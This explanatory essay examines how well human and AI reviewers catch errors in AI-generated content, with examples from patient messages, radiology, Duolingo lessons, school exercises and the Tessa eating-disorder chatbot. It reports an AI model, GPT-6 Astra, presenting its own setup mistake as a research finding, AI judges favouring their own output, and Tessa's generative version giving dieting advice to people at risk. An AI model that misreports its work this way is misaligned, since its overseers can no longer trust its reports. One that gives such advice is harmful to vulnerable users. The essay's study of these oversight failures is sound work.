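Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* argued that an editor can usually assume a human writer has tried to get the facts right, but has to suspect every phrase in an AI draft, including the ones that sound most confident. CNET had published up to 12 AI-written articles in a day.

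### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

Many American patients write to their doctors through online portals, and some portals now offer the doctor a reply drafted by AI. Biro and colleagues tested this form of per-message approval in a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in April 2025. They gave 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages with AI drafts to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained serious errors.

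Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the fourth draft.

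In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor corrected them all. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of careful checking would overestimate how well its doctors check.

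This was a small exercise with no real patients. Every doctor saw AI drafts, so the results cannot show how many would have overlooked the child's symptoms if they had written the reply without one. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which should have made the doctors more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is nearly always right.

### Reviewers who expected mistakes

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, warned their reviewers that the AI could be wrong. Their AI system, also called EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored them without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and were told to verify them rather than copy them. The researchers had secretly changed some of the scores by at least two points, and they analysed 26 of these errors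 that a reviewer could have checked from the video alone.

The reviewers caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They seldom changed their own ratings, even when they disagreed with the AI.

A wrong score is easier to define than a misleading sentence, so the 44% may not apply to prose. But a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, also contained a factual mistake that nobody had planted: its narration put the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. EduPanel correctly flagged the mistake, but all 12 reviewers accepted the explanation when they first watched it, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge.

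When errors are rare, false alarms can outnumber the errors reviewers catch. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are wrong. Reviewers with EduPanel's rates would catch about 9 of them and object to 98 of the 980 sound ones. More than nine in ten objections would be mistaken, and someone would have to look into every objection.

A wrong suggestion can also lead reviewers to make mistakes they would otherwise avoid. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after being shown ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists got 79.7% of the ratings right when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and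 45.5%.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The readings also had no consequences for patients. In a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience protected readers better. When the AI pointed to an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without the AI, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%.

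### Why the errors get through

The mammogram experiment is a clear case of automation bias. Some of the bias may be ordinary deference to advice, since Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A draft also gives the doctor an answer early, so a doctor who reads a sensible paragraph about stomach viruses has to make an effort to look for another.

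Biro and colleagues suspected that the 14 sound drafts had made the doctors less vigilant. Earlier research cited in Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) found that when errors are rare, people check less and miss a larger share of them. A better model can therefore make its reviewers less effective. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 4% to 2% of drafts, but its reviewers relax and their detection rate drops from 60% to 20%. The number of drafts released with an error stays at 16 per 1,000, while the number of errors reported falls from 24 to 4. The organisation would probably mistake this for a great improvement because, as Naito points out, it only sees the errors that someone detects.

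Time pressure has a similar effect. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. A doctor with a full inbox and a tutor who must approve an AI's message while a pupil waits have the same reason to hurry.

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because there is nothing on the page for the reviewer to question. In a study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also spent less time looking at those cancers.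 The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean that there was no cancer.

Doctors sometimes add what a draft leaves out. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require some adjustment in diet. Her doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The doctor knew what causes nausea, and proofreading alone would not have produced the question.

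### The labour of checking

Red Ventures hoped that AI would make articles cheaper. Techdirt's *CNET Insiders Say Tech Outlet Softened Coverage To Please Advertisers* quotes a report by The Verge that the company found its system wrote faster than people, but that the drafts took much longer to edit than a staff writer's copy. In Futurism's *I Work for CNET's Parent Company. Its AI-Generated Articles Disgust Me*, an anonymous employee recalled charts that managers showed at monthly meetings. At first, editing an AI article took longer than writing and editing a human one combined, but the editing time shrank month after month. Better drafts could explain that trend, but so could less careful editing.

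Doctors can ignore a draft, and they usually do. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 health workers in New York and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Better instructions to the model had raised the share used from 12% to 20%. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply. If the 19.4% covers only messages that got a reply, about 4% of all drafts reached a patient. Replies went out 6.76% faster, though staff needed slightly more steps in the inbox.

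Whether drafts save labour depends on how often people use them. Let *w* be the time it takes to write a reply from scratch, *r* the time to read a draft and decide whether to use it, and *e* the time to check and edit one worth using. If doctors use a share *u* of the drafts, the average reply takes

*r* + *u* · *e* + (1 − *u*) · *w*

which is less than *w* only if *u* is greater than *r* / (*w* − *e*). In an invented example, writing takes three minutes and editing takes one. If the doctor needs a minute to judge each draft, drafts save time only when doctors use more than half of them. If a 20-second glance is enough, the threshold falls to 17%, and New York's 19.4% would just pass. But with four more drafts to glance at for every reply, as in New York, the reading time per reply rises to 100 seconds and the threshold to 83%. The obvious improvement is to write drafts only for messages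 that need an answer.

Other clinics have had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies. In several live trials, doctors used 12% to 20% of drafts. In one trial, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, saved no time replying and sent longer replies. In another, the drafts saved no measurable time, but staff reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload. This relief is a benefit, though it may come partly from staff thinking less hard about each message.

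In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, the Dartmouth researchers Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much editing AI drafts need. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, used 144,000 to train models and drew much smaller test sets from the rest. They compared AI drafts with clinicians' replies sentence by sentence. On 300 real messages, only 7% of the average draft's content matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 26% of what the clinician had written. This is roughly like a doctor wanting to send four sentences and getting a draft of fourteen with one useful sentence. The doctor would have to delete thirteen sentences and write three.

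These figures come from three small models that had not been adapted to the task, and leading models may do better. They also include every difference from the clinician's reply as an edit, though a doctor may be happy to send a good answer that differs from their own. According to Dartmouth, adapting the models to clinicians' style reduced the estimated editing by 26%, but the team had not yet measured how long doctors spend editing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the study, guessed that drafts will help substantially once doctors have to edit less than 30% of the content. If they have to change 75%, he said, writing from scratch may be quicker.

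### Where human editing works

Review has been much more effective for some medical notes than it was with Biro's doctors. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *For the record* that it cut the rate of clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, a fall of 88%.

Differences between the tasks help explain the gap. Speech recognition errors often produce nonsense, which is easy to notice. A doctor who dictated a note also knows what it should contain, whereas the doctors in the simulation had to work out the right answer from a stranger's message.

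Newer systems listen to a consultation and have a language model write the summary, which brings back the problem of fluent text. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which 1.47% of sentences in the notes contained invented content and 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts were counted as omissions. About 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A transcript usually has many more sentences than the note, so serious omissions probably outnumber serious inventions. In direct comparisons, clinicians left out more than the AI did. In simulations, editing a draft note took 4.5 minutes on average.

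### Measuring and helping reviewers

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some, as Biro's and Dong's teams did. Suppose a publisher hides 25 errors in 1,000 drafts, and its reviewers find 11 of them (44%) along with 22 real errors. If the reviewers are equally good at finding both kinds, the drafts contained about 50 real errors, of which about 28 remain. The planted errors serve the same purpose as the first reader's list in the two-reader method for textbooks, but the publisher knows that this list is complete. It can also use unaltered drafts to measure the reviewers' false alarm rate.

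Twenty-five planted errors are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 63%, which would leave between 13 and 60 real errors undetected. The planted errors also have to be as hard to find as real ones. EduPanel's reviewers would have looked almost twice as good if tested only on four-point errors as they would have if tested only on two-point errors. In a live service, software must block any planted error that the reviewer approves, so that the test doesn't send a patient the wrong advice.

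Training alone does not prevent doctors from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with serious errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received sound suggestions. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

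Dratsch suggested showing users how probable each output is and teaching them how the system reasons, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society. Accurate probabilities could direct attention to doubtful cases. Explanations are riskier because, as Sánchez warns, a persuasive one can increase doctors' trust without helping them tell right from wrong. Sánchez cites a review favoring links to identified sources. A link to current vaccination guidance would have let Biro's doctors quickly check the outdated advice, but no link in the draft about stomach viruses would have pointed to diabetes.

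A checklist could help reviewers catch omissions by making them answer questions that the draft doesn't address, such as whether the symptoms could be an emergency. Seegmiller and colleagues worked with clinicians to list eight elements of a good reply, including questions about symptoms and a plan in case they get worse. Their evidence is indirect because they gave the list to the models instead of the reviewers. With the list, the models covered more of the elements that clinicians had included, 58% instead of 46% on partly synthetic messages and 80% instead of 74% on real ones. These results don't show whether a busy doctor would use such a list carefully or just tick the boxes.

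A second reader is the most expensive remedy. If two doctors each catch a third of errors independently, together they catch 56%, and three catch 70%. As with textbooks, the gain is smaller if they tend to miss the same errors. If each of EduPanel's 12 reviewers had independently had a 44% chance of noticing the meiosis error, there would have been about a one in a thousand chance of them all missing it, yet they all did. The second reader should read the patient's message before the draft, because otherwise the same fluent answer may mislead both readers.

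Software can sometimes take over part of the second reader's work. Sweden's breast-screening programme normally has two people read each mammogram. In a trial of almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI.

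## Lessons generated in bulk: Duolingo and Alpha School

Duolingo, the American language-learning app, has gone further than Sweden's breast-screening programme by letting AI models do all the checking of some lessons before release. The lessons are episodes of DuoRadio, short audio shows in which the app's cartoon characters talk and learners answer questions about what they heard. Duolingo makes the episodes in advance, so people could listen to them before learners do, but the company says nobody has to.

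### How Duolingo makes an episode

When DuoRadio launched in late 2023, people wrote the scripts, actors recorded them and editors cut the audio. The first 300 episodes took nearly a year. Duolingo described on its blog two failed attempts to speed this up with AI. Scripts that a model wrote from scratch were poor and needed a lot of editing. Machine translations of the English episodes were often inaccurate or too hard for learners.

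Adding more rules to the model's instructions had not worked well. Around the time of a company hackathon in 2024, a small team got much better results by giving the model sentences and exercises that Duolingo's staff had already written for the same course. These examples helped because they showed the model which words and grammar to use.

Once someone starts the process, Duolingo's system now produces episodes with "zero human intervention". The model writes more scripts than Duolingo needs. Other AI prompts, which the company calls evaluators, assess each script for qualities such as naturalness, grammar and logic, and the system drops those that fail. Software then inserts the exercises in a standard order, which the team worked out from data on earlier sessions because the model's placement had been inconsistent. Synthetic voices read the script, and the system publishes the episode.

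With this system, Duolingo went from 300 DuoRadio episodes to more than 15,000 in under two quarters, and from two courses with DuoRadio to more than 25. It said the system cut costs by 99%. These figures come from a company post that ends with a job advertisement, and Duolingo did not explain whether the 99% accounts for the time staff spent building and refining the system. Duolingo also estimated that the old method would have taken more than five years. At 300 episodes a year it would have taken 50 years, so the estimate presumably assumes a much bigger team.

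DuoRadio's daily sessions rose from 500,000 to 5 million in less than six months. This growth is weak evidence of quality, because much of it must come from offering DuoRadio in more courses. Five million daily sessions spread over 15,000 episodes is about 330 per episode, so an error in an average episode would reach about 10,000 listeners in a month.

An audience that size would justify having a person check every episode. In the first section's example, vetting breaks even at 60 views, and the average DuoRadio episode passes that in about four hours. At ten minutes each, listening to all 15,000 episodes would take 2,500 hours, or about 18 months of one person's work, though the job would need people who know each of the languages.

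People still do much of the work before the system starts. In an older description of its methods, Duolingo said that curriculum designers decide what to teach and when, and content developers write the sentences with help from AI tools. Software turned most of these sentences into exercises, but people wrote the comprehension questions. When the company first used language models for lessons, its teachers wrote the prompts and edited the output. For DuoRadio, its learning designers instead write and refine the evaluators' instructions. A badly worded instruction affects the evaluation of every script, not just the few bad ones a tired editor might let through.

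### The 148 courses of April 2025

Duolingo (2025) announced 148 new courses on 30 April 2025, which it had made in less than a year. Its first 100 courses had taken about 12 years. The new courses, mostly for beginners, made its seven most popular non-English languages available in all 28 of the app's interface languages. Staff build one base course and then adapt it for speakers of other languages, using AI "to create and validate content".

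According to *Machine Translation in Action*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, AI translates the base course. If each of the seven languages has one base course, a mistake in that course could appear in about 21 of the new courses. Correcting the base course could then fix the mistake in all of them, but it wouldn't fix mistakes introduced by the translation.

Translation can also leave a course badly matched to its learners. In Spanish, "I like TV" is something like "TV is pleasing to me", and Duolingo's designers planned to teach this construction late and slowly to English speakers. Italian has the same construction, so an Italian taking a direct translation of the English speakers' Spanish course would spend lessons on something they already knew, even if every sentence in it was correct. Duolingo says it customises the base course but doesn't say by how much.

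There is very little independent evidence on the quality of these lessons. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Lessons from the Language Learning Students' Perspective* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five people, too few to estimate how common errors are. *Machine Translation in Action* reported that Duolingo's own staff would switch from quality reviews to producing data for training AI.

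### A French course without "and" or "or"

Duolingo uses a similar system to write the single sentences that make up most of its courses. Cheong (2025) described it in a post on the company's blog, *How we used AI to speed up content production by 5X*. A model writes candidate sentences from a lesson plan, evaluators label them, and a selection program picks the ones with the right labels. In Cheong's example, an evaluator marks one sentence as illogical because it describes somebody running up a fridge. Another sentence is too hard because the learner has not yet seen the word "participate".

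Cheong then mentioned that the system had once produced an entire French course without the words for "and" or "or" (*et* and *ou*). Every sentence in the course could still have been grammatical, sensible and easy enough for a beginner, so an evaluator that checks one sentence at a time could have approved them all.

Cheong's point about the episode was that Duolingo staff had found the automated system hard to follow until they built tools to monitor it. Cheong did not say that learners had received a broken course, though Neowin's headline, *Duolingo's AI content push backfires; an entire course loses key words*, might suggest it. The only courses Cheong listed as already using fully automated sentences were Spanish ones, so the company may have caught the problem before release.

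The missing words were an error in the set as a whole, which a reviewer can miss even after checking every item perfectly. An error in a single item, such as a wrong date, is visible on the page.

Checking items one at a time can even cause set errors. Cheong did not explain what went wrong with the French course, but it could have happened this way. Suppose a model writes 1,000 sentences, and 200 of them contain *et* or *ou*. These sentences tend to be longer, so the difficulty evaluator passes only 5% of them, compared with 60% of the rest. Of the 490 sentences that pass, only 10 contain either word. Their share has fallen from 20% to 2%, even though each rejection was defensible.

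Sets of AI-written material can lack variety even without a fault this obvious. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) had six models write maths problems for 20 school units and compared them with 1,477 problems from a well-regarded human-written curriculum. They first removed problems that were unclear, unsolvable or off topic. Among the remaining problems, the models' overlapped 73% to 136% more in wording than the human-written ones and were 41% to 112% more similar in meaning.

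The researchers found the same pattern in comments on pupils' essays. Requests for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling, appeared in 48% of teachers' comments and 73% of the models'. Each of those comments may be useful, but a pupil who gets little else learns to tidy sentences and seldom has to rethink an argument.

### Checks on the whole set

Software can find many errors that show up only across a whole set of sentences by counting. If a tenth of ordinary beginners' sentences contain *et*, the chance that 100 sentences picked at random all lack it is about 1 in 38,000. A word count would have shown in seconds that the word was missing from the French course.

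| Check | What the software counts | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Uses of each word that the course should teach | No *et* or *ou* |
| Topic balance | Items on each topic, and of each type of task | Maths problems that nearly all ask for a calculation |
| Duplicates | Overlap between pairs of items | One word problem repeated with new names and numbers |
| Answer positions | How often each option is the right one | A quiz that pupils can pass by always choosing B |
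| Slant | Who appears in which role, or which side's arguments appear | Engineers who are nearly always men |

A check for duplicates can miss that a problem about Maria's 12 apples is essentially the same as one about Tom's 15 pears. Tan and colleagues therefore replaced names and numbers with placeholders before comparing the texts. With 15,000 items there are about 112 million pairs, which is too many for people to compare but feasible for a computer.

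Somebody still has to decide what the counts should be, which is easy for *et* and much harder for slant. A history course that gives two sides equal space may be fair, or it may give undue weight to a claim that few historians believe. Whoever sets the target can use it for political capture, much as the Texas board could with its lists of omissions.

Set errors also need a different remedy. If a French course lacks *et*, the publisher has to add sentences, not delete them. Asking a model for variety does not work very well. When Tan and colleagues told models to produce 20 different responses at once, or trained them further on human examples, most of the extra variety was in the wording, and the responses still required the same few kinds of work from pupils.

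### Why an AI reviewer may miss what an AI writer got wrong

Cheong considers the evaluators the most critical part of Duolingo's system, and argues that AI is often better at checking whether a sentence follows a rule than at writing one that does. This is plausible for narrow rules. A model handling vocabulary, grammar and a plot at once may use a word that learners have not seen, and a second prompt that looks only for such words should find it.

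The argument is weaker when the writing model's mistake comes from something it learned wrong, because a reviewer built on the same model probably learned it wrong too. Suppose a model writes 10,000 exercises and gets 400 wrong. Half the errors are slips, such as a miscopied number, and the AI reviewer catches 90% of those. The other half come from things the model learned wrong, and the reviewer catches 10% of those. It finds 200 errors and misses 200, of which 180 are the second kind. A publisher that tested the reviewer only on slips would think it caught 90% of all errors and would expect about 22 to remain. Running the same reviewer again would remove most of the remaining slips but few of the other errors.

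A model may also rate its own style of work too highly. The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own office and graded the results as it would an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met that standard, and that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A reviewer with that preference would reject some of the best items and keep those that resemble its own work.

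*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a model misjudging its own work in an earlier round of these tests. GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, even though its own results contained evidence of the mistake.

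Researchers disagree about how strong self-preference is. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges ranked medical answers from their own exact model higher than other judges did, even with a scoring guide. But the study did not compare the judges with doctors, so some of those answers may have deserved the higher ranking. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticizes much of the earlier research for not properly separating a model's bias from its skill. This objection applies less to Epoch's result, because the human work was better by Epoch's own standard.

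The usual remedy is to use judges from several companies. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small models from different families matched human ratings better than one large model did. It also cites evidence that judges favour text that is familiar to them, whichever model wrote it. This limits the value of a mixed panel because models from different companies write alike, and if a bland exercise is familiar to all of them, they will all pass it. A consistent judge is also not necessarily a good one. In another study the paper cites, two small models gave highly repeatable scores that had little to do with what people thought.

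### AI reviewers of school material, measured in 2026

The most useful figures come from Campus AI, an app that generates practice exercises from documents students upload. A panel of AI models rejects about 36% of the exercises. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced teachers rated 446 exercises that the panel had accepted. They called 86.5% of them good and 2.2% factually wrong. Another 5.6% were confusing, and 3.6% had more than one valid answer, so a student could answer correctly and be marked wrong.

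These figures imply that the panel caught at most 81% of the faulty exercises. Of every 1,000 exercises, it rejects 360 and passes 640, of which about 86 are faulty. The detection rate would be 81% if all 360 rejected exercises were faulty, and 68% if half of them were. Nobody rated the rejected exercises, so the true rate could be lower still. The teachers' ratings were also an imperfect measure of quality. Two teachers rated the same 37 exercises and agreed that 26 were good.

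Beauchesne and colleagues, who work for the company, also found that students reached 80% accuracy after a median of about seven attempts, close to the result for material designed by experts. This suggests that the exercises are good enough to learn from, but it can't be used to detect factual errors. The app marks students against its own answers, so when one of those answers is wrong, a student who learns it is marked correct.

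Campus AI has a stronger case than Duolingo for leaving the review to machines. Its students made 1.8 million attempts at exercises on 567,000 points of knowledge, or about three attempts per point, so very few people would benefit if a teacher spent ten minutes reviewing any one exercise.

Tan and colleagues also used a panel of three AI judges to screen their maths problems. The judges disagreed on 1,616 problems, and human reviewers overturned the majority verdict in 26.2% of those cases. Common faults included multiple-choice questions without a correct answer and references to missing diagrams. The reviewers checked only the disputed problems, so if all three judges missed the same error, no person would have reviewed that problem.

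AI reviewers can also raise too many false alarms. MagicSchool, whose AI tools millions of teachers use, ran 2.5 million automated evaluations over six months. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes how false alarms overwhelmed the analysts investigating the failures. The company rewrote its criteria to count only clear and serious faults as failures, changed some of the judge models, and began requiring several runs of a judge to agree before reporting a failure.

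Requiring several runs to agree reduces false alarms but lets more bad items through. Suppose a judge flags 80% of bad items and 5% of sound ones. In a batch of 10,000 with 100 bad items, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 495. If three independent runs must all agree, there is about one false alarm, but only 51 of the bad items get flagged. Runs of the same judge are not really independent, so both effects would be smaller in practice. MagicSchool tested its new settings on invented examples of severe failures, which was sensible because those are the most important to catch.

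When experts disagree with an AI reviewer, the reviewer hasn't always made an error. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), experts examined several models' evaluations of school science materials, and their disagreements with the models often reflected different ideas of good science teaching. Measuring how often an AI reviewer misses wrong answers doesn't settle such disagreements, so a publisher also has to choose whose idea of a good lesson the reviewer should apply.

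### Alpha School

Alpha School, an American chain of private schools, relies on software for much of its academic teaching. Pupils spend about two hours each morning with an AI tutor and the afternoon in workshops on subjects such as public speaking. Tuition at most campuses costs $40,000 to $75,000 a year, according to Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*

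404 Media's *'Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs'* (2026) reported that Alpha School's AI was generating faulty lessons, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. According to the company's documents, the lessons sometimes did "more harm than good". In an interview for WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), the reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, described poorly constructed lesson plans and illogical multiple-choice questions.

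Alpha School told WBUR that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its technology, its privacy practices and its approach to AI. In the same statement, the school said it was committed to research-backed education and high standards, but it did not address the multiple-choice questions or the internal documents. A spokesperson later told Scientific American that the school's learning scientists spend their days "poking holes in everything constantly" to improve it.

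The spokesperson's description is compatible with the leaked documents. If the documents are as 404 Media described them, people at the company were looking for faults and finding them, but that protects pupils only if somebody withdraws the faulty lessons. The word "sometimes" also leaves the error rate open, since it could mean one harmful lesson in 1,000 or one in ten.

Errors may last longer at Alpha than in an ordinary school. A teacher who sees a multiple-choice question with no right answer can tell the class to skip it, but the adults who supervise Alpha's pupils are generally not trained teachers. Carl Hendrick, one of the school's learning scientists, argues that software has an advantage because the company can update it in every classroom at once. That speeds up the correction once the company acts on a report, but a child first has to realise that the question is wrong, and many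 will assume the mistake is their own.

Alpha cites strong results in standard tests of maths and reading. It has not released the underlying data, and Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the tests, told Scientific American that the scores may reflect who attends the school. The company planned to expand to about 50 campuses in autumn 2026 and has begun testing versions of its model in three public schools, two in Houston and one in Springfield, Massachusetts. The public schools will have a much broader mix of pupils, which should make it easier to separate the effect of the lessons from the effect of coming from a family that can pay for them.

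## Tessa: a scripted chatbot that began to generate its own answers

Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders, at first sent users only text that people had written. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and elsewhere based it on Student Bodies, an online course they had already tested. The course worked better when a human moderator encouraged participants, but paying moderators for everyone at risk would have cost too much, so the researchers hoped a chatbot could provide some of that encouragement.

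### The script and the trial

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how Tessa worked. The chatbot led users by text through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise, critical comments and the ideal of thinness. Tessa asked a question, the user could type anything in reply, and the program sent its next scripted message. At some points an AI classifier labelled the user's answer as positive, negative or unsure, and rules picked the reply written for that label. The technology company X2AI, later renamed Cass, supplied the platform, which came with its own ready-made modules, including one for users in crisis.

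*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. According to MDedge, 352 got the chatbot and 348 went on a waiting list. After six months, worries about weight and shape had fallen further in the chatbot group, by 0.19 standard deviations. This is a small effect. The average chatbot user did better than about 58% of the women on the waiting list, where 50% would mean no effect. The groups did not differ in depression, anxiety or how far they had absorbed the ideal of thinness.

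More encouragingly, the odds of staying free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high with the chatbot as on the waiting list, though the plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3.6 times. Some of that benefit may come from getting any attention at all. In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) wanted future trials to use a control chatbot that gives advice on another topic.

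### Approved sentences after the wrong message

The developers also read Tessa's transcripts. Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent it 52,129 messages. Seven reviewers went through these messages and about 105,000 that Tessa sent. Chan and colleagues published some of the worst exchanges.

Tessa asked one user for a small healthy eating goal. The user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa invited her to pat herself on the back for her hard work. Another user said she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that she could recall feeling confident. A third wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends or achievements, and Tessa answered, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!"

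A clinician reading the script would have had no reason to reject any of these replies, because they are harmful only after certain messages. Unlike a textbook reviewer, who sees each sentence in the context where pupils will read it, the reviewer of a chatbot script sees only one side of the conversation. If a script has 200 open questions and three replies to each, a clinician can read all 600 replies in a few hours, but each reply has to suit every message that might trigger it, and nobody can list those messages.

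Reviewers can still guess at the worst answers, such as "Don't eat" from someone at risk of anorexia who is asked about their eating goals. If clinicians wrote ten troubling answers to each of the 200 questions and spent 30 seconds checking each exchange, the checking would take about 17 hours.

Tessa also overreacted at times. One user wrote that she was only hurting herself with negative talk about her body. The words "hurting myself" set off the crisis module, which asked whether she had thought of taking her life. She said no, but the conversation looped until she wrote "I broke the bot" and left for good. The team kept the module anyway because it might catch a real emergency.

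The developers' main remedy was to replace praise with neutral wording. Tessa would now thank a user who typed "Don't eat" for thinking about the question. That reply is safe after almost any message because it is generic, but Chan and colleagues acknowledged that it did not address the plan not to eat. They also wrote more specific replies for some negative answers. In the 26,305 user messages they reviewed from 10 March 2020 onwards, they found only several minor errors.

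The reviewers were judging their own product, and the team did not measure how well they agreed with each other. They spent at most 60 hours on more than 150,000 lines, or less than a second and a half per line. That is enough time to notice congratulations after "Don't eat", but perhaps not subtler problems.

Sharp and colleagues took the reply about "great qualities" as evidence that Tessa was not truly rule-based, because it included the AI classifier. According to the developers, however, Tessa had been sending everyone the same fixed reply to that question, and the classifier was part of the solution. The classifier made mistakes of its own, such as treating "No, sorry" as a yes, but a script without one would have been even less likely to detect despair.

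Buttons avoid much of the problem. If users pick from four answers instead of typing, a script with 200 questions has 800 pairs of answer and reply, and clinicians can read them all. But none of the four answers may be what the user wanted to say. Some scripted chatbots for eating disorders, including JEM, are still in use. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) evaluated JEM with real users in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*.

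### The 2022 upgrade

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity that had funded Tessa's development, put the chatbot on its website in February 2022. Cass ran it for free. Later that year, Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, called this an "enhanced question and answer feature". It used generative AI, so Tessa could now send answers that nobody had written or read.

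The upgrade dealt with the scripted Tessa's poor ability to answer questions. When it asked a user to commit to "no fat talk" and she asked what that was, it had no answer. Chan and colleagues had suggested using its transcripts to develop an AI-driven version as the next step if the script proved effective. But Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team, said in 2023 that AI was not ready for this group of people.

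In May 2023 NEDA was about to close its helpline, whose staff had recently unionised, and news reports said that Tessa would replace it. NEDA denied this. Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* (2023) reports that a spokesperson called Tessa a "rule-based, guided conversation" and cited its testing on 700 women. Tessa's generative feature had already been in place for months by then.

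The reports prompted Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from an eating disorder, to ask the chatbot how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reported that the chatbot's list of ideas included "healthy eating habits" and that, when she asked for details, it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. A focus on losing weight can feed an eating disorder, though weight-loss programmes often give similar advice. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reported that the psychologist Alexis Conason got the same kind of answers. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organisation screenshots.

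Rauws said that Cass had restricted the AI to authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers. The diet advice, for instance, came with a recommendation to consult a healthcare provider. But advice from sources that are authoritative for the general public can still be wrong for these users.

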